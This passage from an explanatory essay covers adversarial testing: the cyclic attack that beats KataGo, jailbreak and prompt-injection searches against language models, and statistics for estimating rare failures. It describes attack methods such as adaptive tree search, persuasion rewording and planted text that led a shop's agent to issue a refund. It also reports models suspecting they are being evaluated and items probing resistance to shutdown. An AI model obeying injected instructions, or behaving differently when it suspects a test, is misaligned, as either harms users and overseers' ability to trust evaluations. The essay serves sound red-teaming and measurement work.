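Search can correct the misjudgement when the trap is shallow. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary learned to set traps that took longer to close by training against opponents that searched more. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in wins against weaker search. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a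 losing move in all five positions the researchers tested from games it had lost at 1 million visits.

### Novices beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, played both adversaries. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. The cyclic adversary also played the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level.

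The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search assumed its human opponents would reply as KataGo would. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the humans would have changed the results much, since the adversaries also did poorly against KataGo networks they had not trained on. The effect of extra search also supports their view. Go programs normally get stronger with more visits, but going beyond 600 did not help the adversary and may have hurt it.

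### Other programs and human players

The researchers also tested the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against two independently built Go programs, both at settings that should make them superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so those predictions were often wrong.

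These win rates are low, but the adversary is weak enough that novices can beat it. One of the researchers calculated in a comment on the post that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the top 250. The adversary won by using the cyclic attack. Wu also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on test positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged groups that formed rings. He thinks the adversary won less often mainly because it had not trained against these programs.

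Pelrine learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He would build a small group inside the program's area, let the program surround it, and loosely surround the resulting ring. He would then cut off the ring's escape while keeping enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring would decide the game.

On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available there at the time. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it 3, 5 and 9 extra stones at the start. A professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost never lose to any human or program. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the strategy to beat ELF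 OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

Pelrine had to adapt the idea to different programs and starting positions, so memorising a sequence of moves would not have been enough. The wins also required skill, because the attacker must hold enough of the board elsewhere. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its readers probably could not do it, and compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess.

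### Whether these programs are superhuman

The post takes its title from the argument that a program is not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it reliably. One commenter objected that part of the credit belongs to the algorithm that found the strategy, which used 7% to 14% of KataGo's training compute. The commenter added that if someone queried a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw, it would be debatable whether that person had beaten him.

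The author answered that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit.

Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American that his team had started using the phrase "typically superhuman". This fits Wu's view that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

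Wu's distinction is more useful than the verdict in the title because both of his descriptions can be true of one program. A professional who didn't know about the cyclic attack would lose nearly every game to KataGo. With this attack, Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, far more than it needs to be rated above every human.

A human champion who lost to this strategy would probably study the game and avoid the trap next time. A frozen program doesn't learn from its losses, so an attacker who finds one weakness can keep using it until someone retrains or patches the program. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can still rely on it in most positions, but a tournament organiser who offers a cash prize for beating it should expect someone to win the prize.

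## Searching for failures in language models

Searching a language model for failures requires both an attacker and a judge to decide whether an output is a failure, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo needed no judge because the rules of Go decide who has won. Published searches mostly concern jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as the planted forum text that led a shop's agent to refund an order.

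### Setting up the search

The tester first defines the target behaviours precisely enough that two people would agree on whether the model had produced one. The prompts come either from a fixed set, given unchanged to every model, or from an adaptive attacker that revises them after seeing the model's replies. The tester chooses a judge, sets a budget for each target, and reports the share of targets on which the attacker succeeded within that budget.

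Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a search of this kind on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The goal was to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. The attacker was an uncensored open model, chosen so that its own refusals would not limit the search, and it had access only to the target model's text output.

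Franco counts one whole search on one request as one attempt. In the largest search, the attacker could rewrite a request over 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams, so one attempt could involve up to 96 prompts. The resulting success rate is therefore much higher than the chance that a single message succeeds.

One model scored the replies during the search, and a panel of five models from five companies then reviewed every reply the first model had flagged. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the reply harmful. In one set of searches against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged attempts, which lowered the success rate from about 49% to 7.66%.

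The panel's judges disagreed a good deal. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20.0% of the reviewed replies as harmful, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful. About a fifth of the replies confirmed as harmful opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so judges have to read each reply to the end. The panel could remove false alarms but not recover successes that the first scorer had missed, so the final rates are probably too low.

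### The attempt curve

An attempt curve shows the share of targets that an attacker has broken after *k* attempts on each. If $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on target *i*, and this chance stays the same from one attempt to the next, the curve for *N* targets is

$$\text{ASR}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. This is the formula for pass@k with the attacker's successes in place of the agent's.

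If every target has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times breaks 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of the targets. But if 1% of the targets always fail and the rest never do, the attacker breaks only 1% however many times it tries. A tester who makes one attempt per target measures 1% in both cases, so that result is compatible with anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts. The rate could exceed 63% if the attacker learns from its failures, since later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

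Single-attempt failure rates can also rank two models in the wrong order. For example, model A might always fail on 2% of targets and never on the others, while model B has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any target.

| Attempts per target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 63% |

Model B looks twice as safe after one attempt and is about thirty times worse after 100.

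Real models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the strongest prompt injections from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success against every target, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The observed rate is close to this at ten attempts but far lower at 100, because some targets are much harder than others. Still, 44% of the attacks that had failed ten times succeeded within the next 90 attempts, or about 0.65% per attempt, a seventh of the rate on the first try.

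### What the rate divides by

Testers also need to say whether they divide successes by targets or by attempts. Suppose a tester can make up to 100 attempts on each of ten targets, and one target always fails while the other nine never do. The rate per target is 10%. If the tester makes all 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed, so the rate per attempt is also 10%. If the tester moves to the next target after a success, only one of 901 attempts succeeds, and the tester can truthfully report 0.11% per attempt.

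Anthropic measured the success rate per attempt when it tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of its attempts against Opus 4.5 alone and in 1.4% once Anthropic had added its improved safeguards. Each figure comes from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the 1.4% represents 31 to 45 successes, which could all have come from one environment or been spread over every one. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in about three-quarters of the environments within 100 attempts.

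### Fixed sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed prompt set usually consists of attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers can train on them, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out for fixed attacks in general. A defence built after the set was published therefore tends to score well on it, even if a new attack would succeed as easily as before.

In Franco's study, six fixed templates applied to every request succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive tree search, in which the attacker develops several versions of a request and drops the weak ones, succeeded on 8.52% and 5.02% of the same requests. A tree search uses more prompts than a template, so the budgets were unequal. But even if every template success came on a different request, the six templates together succeeded on only about 1% of the requests put to Opus 4.8.

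Fixed test sets also stop distinguishing between good models. When evaluating GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the prompts on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had been consistently safe, because the full set was "highly saturated". OpenAI says in a later post that its newest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, but that its previous models are highly vulnerable to prompt injections from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models.

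*The Attacker Moves Second* reports the same pattern for published defences. Attackers who adapted to 12 defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

An adaptive test can also overstate a model's robustness if the developer trained the model against the same attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and says this made the model much more robust to prompt injection. But on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives these figures, which accompanied the release of a competing model. Both results can be true if the training protected the model mainly against attacks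 like GPT-Red's. A tester should therefore use at least one attacker that was not used in the training.

The score on an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. A fixed set gives every model the same prompts, so it remains an easy way to check that a new version resists old attacks as well as the previous one did. The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), but in another test, built by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded against it more often than against Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5.

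*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies several defences used together, reports the limits of its budget well. Every rate in it comes from an attacker who knew the defence, and it identifies the one defence that the researchers lacked the budget to test adaptively. Without that note, readers might take the defence's good score as evidence that it is strong.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

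Franco attacked all three Claude models with the tree search and with a persuasion method that rewords each request once, without feedback from the model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, among all attempts and among only those the model replied to.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
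| Both methods, all attempts | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Across tree search and persuasion, Fable 5 was the hardest model to break and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest. But Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, on 44% of attempts. Among the attempts that each model answered, tree search worked almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from its empty replies. Its advantage under persuasion remained after this adjustment, with Fable 5.1 failing almost 14 times as often as Fable 5.

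Franco describes the persuasion result as a comparison among prompts that all three models answered, but each model's adjusted rate covers the attempts that model answered, whether or not the others did. If Fable 5 stayed silent on the most dangerous requests and replied to the milder ones, its rate is based on an easier set of requests than Opus 4.8's. A tester could avoid this by comparing the models only on requests that all three answered, though an adaptive attacker would still word those requests differently for each model.

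Pooling the two methods also understates how often a determined attacker could succeed, since that attacker would try both. The share of requests that at least one method broke must lie between the higher of the two rates and their sum. This range is 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5, and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1.

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges must call a reply harmful for it to count as harmful. If one or two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly worse. If three or more are required, Fable 5.1 is worse, and when all five are required, the rates are 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

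Another problem is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others, with a newer attacking model that may have been better at the job. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would raise the rates for both methods about equally, whereas the gap between the two Fable models is much larger under persuasion. The paper reports a gap of exactly zero for answered attempts under tree search, but its own table gives rates of 9.74% and 12.07%. The premise that both rates would rise equally is also doubtful. Persuasion rewords a request once, so it depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can make up for weak writing by trying again. A better writer might therefore gain more under persuasion. The first-stage scorer for the tree search also changed, and the panel confirmed 94% of what it flagged in Fable 5.1's replies, against 60% for Fable 5. That suggests the newer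 scorer was stricter and may have missed some of Fable 5.1's failures. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker and scorer would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

Each model was weakest on a different group of requests. The highest rates were 26.7% for Opus 4.8, on phishing and ransomware; 21.7% for Fable 5, on misinformation; and 45.6% for Fable 5.1, on psychological manipulation. Some subcategories have as few as 28 requests, so chance will somewhat inflate the highest of 55 rates, but 45.6% is far too high for chance to explain. A company choosing among these models would learn more from the rates in the categories its customers are likely to ask about than from the overall ranking.

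### Refusal rate and robustness

Refusing more requests lowers the attack success rate, but whether that counts as robustness depends on what the reader wants to know. A user who receives an empty reply gets nothing harmful, so the rate over all attempts is the right one for estimating how much harmful text the system produces. The rate over answered attempts helps predict what would happen if the developer loosened the filters. Franco tested only harmful requests, so the study can't show how often Fable 5 would also return empty replies to honest users.

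Developers adjust this balance between versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the older filters were blocking many requests unnecessarily. This is Anthropic's own claim, and testing it would require giving both versions the same attacker and the same honest requests.

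Refusals are also harder to count for Fable 5.2, because when its filters block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic sends the user a reply from Opus 4.8 instead. A tester has to record which model wrote each reply, or a weakness in Opus 4.8 could be counted against Fable 5.2.

Anthropic counted wrongful refusals separately for Haiku 5.5, as the refund agent's specification does. The model responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones, down from 3.05% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. As a coding agent, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests, up from 66.6%. A single refusal rate over all requests would not have shown that the model became stricter with malicious users and more lenient with honest ones.

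Resistance to prompt injection is a separate problem because the model has to ignore planted instructions and still do the user's job. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. Among the models Anthropic compared as agents, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests from users and the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work.

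### Repeated-attempt rates in system cards

Anthropic's cards give success rates at several attempt counts, so they can be compared with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The rows of this table come from different tests, and only the two Gray Swan rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are comparable with each other.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
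|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so about a fifth of the targets seem to have been close to immune to this attacker. Safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

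For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rates after 15 attempts are not far below what they would be if attempts succeeded independently, so 15 attempts probably fell well short of the point where the curve flattens. The rates rose about tenfold between one attempt and 15. The 0.2% rate matters little to an attacker who can send a thousand e-mails to a company's agent, and the rates at one and 15 attempts are not enough to predict the rate at a thousand.

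How an attack reaches the model matters as much as the number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates fixed jailbreak sets, jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. OpenAI says in the card that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. A longer conversation gives the attacker more chances, but its turns are not independent attempts, because the model sees everything said so far. Failure rates per conversation and per attempt therefore need separate curves.

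### When the search finds nothing

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter, we could be 95% confident that the same attacker, with the same budget, could break less than 2.3% of all such scenarios. That bound does not apply to a better attacker or a larger budget, and test designers do not draw attack scenarios at random from the web.

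A result of zero failures is more convincing if the same search finds failures in another system. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of training, and VentureBeat reported that attacks succeeded much more often in those environments than in coding tests. This kind of test can therefore find failures, so the result for Opus 5 is evidence of a real improvement. Testers without an older model for comparison can plant a known weakness in a copy of the system and check whether the search finds it.

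An attack success rate of zero in one setting does not carry over to another. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, but most attacks succeeded when the same model operated a graphical interface. In later coding tests, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8. Either that model was weaker or the test was stronger, and we can't tell which from the two rates alone. Similarly, KataGo's adversary won almost no games against KataGo with search until it had trained for longer.

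Unlike a Go program, a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model with looser safeguards) more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A search may find no failures in such a model partly because the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

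Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5. Because of the model's capabilities, Anthropic still released it with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, accepting that its filters would block some harmless requests.

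## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 test conversations without issuing a forbidden refund. Its true failure rate could still be one in 2,000, because an agent that fails that often gets through 1,000 independent conversations without a failure 61% of the time. The tester can still work out how high the rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

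$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. A single failure among those 3 million raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

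A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. At that rate, a million uses produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A developer who wants a 95% chance of no failure in *N* uses needs a rate below about 0.05/*N*, and the rule of three gives a bound that low only when the test is about sixty times as large as the deployment (*n* ≈ 60*N*). Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need far fewer trials, either by extrapolating from more likely failures or by making the failure artificially common and correcting for that afterwards.

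### Elicitation probability and three kinds of risk

A tester who records only whether each reply was a failure doesn't learn how likely each query was to produce one. Two queries may both get a harmless reply, even though one would get a harmful reply one time in fifty and the other one time in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. For a deployment of *n* queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it defines three risks.

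- Worst-query risk is the highest of the *n* elicitation probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as one half.
- Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one query produces the behaviour when each query gets one reply:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Two models can have the same average elicitation probability of 0.01% over 10,000 queries for different reasons. In the first model, every query has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour. In the second, one query always produces it and the rest never do.

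| Measure | Risk spread evenly | Risk in one query |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% |

A developer can block a single bad query, but this doesn't work when the risk is spread evenly over many queries. Jones and colleagues found evenly spread risk in real models too, where the aggregate risk was high even though no single query had a high elicitation probability.

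### Extrapolating to the worst query

Define *Q(n)* so that one in *n* queries has an elicitation probability of at least *Q(n)*. The highest elicitation probability among *n* random queries is usually near *Q(n)*, so Jones and colleagues use *Q(n)* to forecast worst-query risk. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of *Q*(100) and *Q*(1,000), but it is too small to estimate *Q*(100,000) directly.

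Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, helps here. For a wide class of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of curves, one of which is the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with *p* and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a valid probability. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the share of queries that score above ψ, written *S*(ψ), falls off exponentially when ψ is large:

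$$S(\psi)=1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

Here μ sets the location of the curve and β its spread. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, with *a* = −1/β and *b* = μ/β. At the score that one query in *n* exceeds, *S* is 1/*n*, so

$$-\ln n=a\,\psi_n+b\quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The paper prints ln *n* − *b* in the formula for $\psi_n$, but the preceding step implies ln *n* + *b*. For example, suppose the worst-query probability in a test is 0.0001 at 100 queries and 0.001 at 1,000. The scores are −2.220 and −1.933, and the line through these two points has *a* = −8.00 and *b* = −22.38. At 100,000 queries, the correct formula gives a score of −1.357, or a probability of about 0.02, while the printed formula gives a probability of 0.99. The printed formula also gives 0.97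 at 100 queries, where the measured probability was 0.0001.

A quicker way to do the same calculation by hand is to multiply −ln *p* by a constant factor, 3/4 in this example, for each tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | −ln *p* | Worst-query probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 |

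If the probability kept growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, it would be 0.1 at 100,000 queries, 1 at a million and 10 at ten million, which is impossible for a probability.

The forecast is sensitive to the few data points used to fit it. If the measured value at 1,000 queries had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast at 100,000 would be 0.06, nearly three times as high. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores in the test, which makes the forecast somewhat more stable, but ten is still a small sample.

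The choice of the Gumbel over the other two families rests on an analogy with training language models. In training, the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used, and drawing more queries in search of a bad one is a little like using more computation. The analogy doesn't prove that the Gumbel is the right choice, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

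### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions. Jones and colleagues then calculated the probability that Claude models would answer with one specific harmful sentence, a calculation that takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled replies. They repeatedly split the queries into a test set of 100 to 1,000 and a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast from the test set with the actual result in the deployment. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, not just the highest ten.

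The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, though 72% of them came within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests improved the forecasts, and 86% were within a factor of ten with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000.

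For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The log-normal method underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time and the Gumbel-tail method 34%. A method equally likely to err in either direction would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate risk, though its underestimates would still give a developer false reassurance.

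Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary, non-malicious use. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular product) and asked the model two-option questions in which one answer was, for example, to resist being shut down. On individual questions, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 24% of cases and the log-normal method in roughly 90%. When they combined the results of ten questions, neither method was clearly better, as the log-normal method had the smaller absolute error and the Gumbel-tail method the smaller logarithmic error.

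The probability of one exact sentence is a convenient stand-in, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest value seen in the test was used as the forecast. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but some deployment query did, the forecasts gave a warning 75% of the time.

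The forecasts were less useful for deciding how to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating many attack queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. Where the options differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

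### Making the failure common and correcting for it

A sample of 100 replies is too small to measure an elicitation probability much below 1%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that far lower probabilities are common. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models trained to refuse them. For each request, they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

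| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer per request but differ by ten points after 10,000. An automated judge marked the answers, and even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would inflate the right-hand column considerably. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests, but by the rule of three, each of those requests could still have an elicitation probability of up to 3 in 10,000.

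Importance sampling reaches lower probabilities with fewer samples. The tester samples replies from a shifted version of the model in which the failure is common, then weights each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Angell and colleagues make the shifted version by altering the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model writes the exact reply *x*, $q(x)$ is the same probability for the shifted model, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

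$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

On average this estimate is exactly right, because the *q* in the weight cancels the probability *q* with which the shifted model produces each reply. For this to hold, the shifted model must give some probability to every harmful reply that the original could write.

For example, suppose the original model produces a harmful reply once in 100,000 samples and the shifted model once in ten, with each harmful reply made 10,000 times as likely. Among 500 samples from the shifted model, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000. Collecting 50 harmful replies from the original model would take about five million samples.

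The method goes wrong when the shifted model makes only some kinds of failure more common. Suppose the original model can also fail in a second, equally rare way, and the shift doesn't make that kind more common. The true probability is now 2 in 100,000. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the truth. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 1 and pushes the estimate to about a hundred times the truth. The estimate is still correct on average, but only over far more tests than anyone would run. A stronger shift can therefore make the estimate worse. It produces more harmful replies, but they are less like the original model's, and Angell and colleagues found that the best setting balanced the two.

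With that setting, they matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction was larger for rarer behaviour. The check is weakest for rare behaviour, where the method would be most useful, because a probability of one in 10,000 means about one expected harmful reply in the 10,000 reference samples. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in those samples. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

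Because the estimates take little compute, the researchers could also test how much a request's wording matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and avoiding any jailbreak. The wording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling supports the general finding. In 100 samples per request, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of the original requests, and to 31% when each was replaced by its most dangerous rewording. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the request is safe.

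Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. If *F*(τ) is the share of measured queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request into both parts, so the new queries were new only in their phrasing. The formula also gives zero for any threshold above the highest measured value, so estimating the risk beyond that point requires a fitted tail such as the Gumbel. Importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities used in the forecast.

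### Down to one in a billion

Weights become harder to control as the output gets longer, because the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for each of its tokens. If the shifted model makes every token 10% less likely than the original does, a 100-token reply has a weight of about 38,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to limit this by adjusting the model's parameters step by step until the event becomes common. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the original and tightens when the estimates become unstable. They need only a signal that rises as the output gets nearer to the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build their shifted model.

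The tests covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using two small models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities below one in 10 million that depended on whether particular tokens appeared in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute used to adjust the model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These estimates are imprecise, but they can distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million.

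They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Nobody can yet do that for an agent deleting a customer's database, and it may be hard to find a signal that shows how close an agent is to doing so.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a different method that needs no shifted model. It moves through possible outputs by repeatedly changing one into another, favouring those that score higher on some measure of the behaviour. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events, it found no instances of those with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Small changes to a text rarely lead from an ordinary output to an isolated group of failures.

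### Rare inputs to a model that always answers the same way

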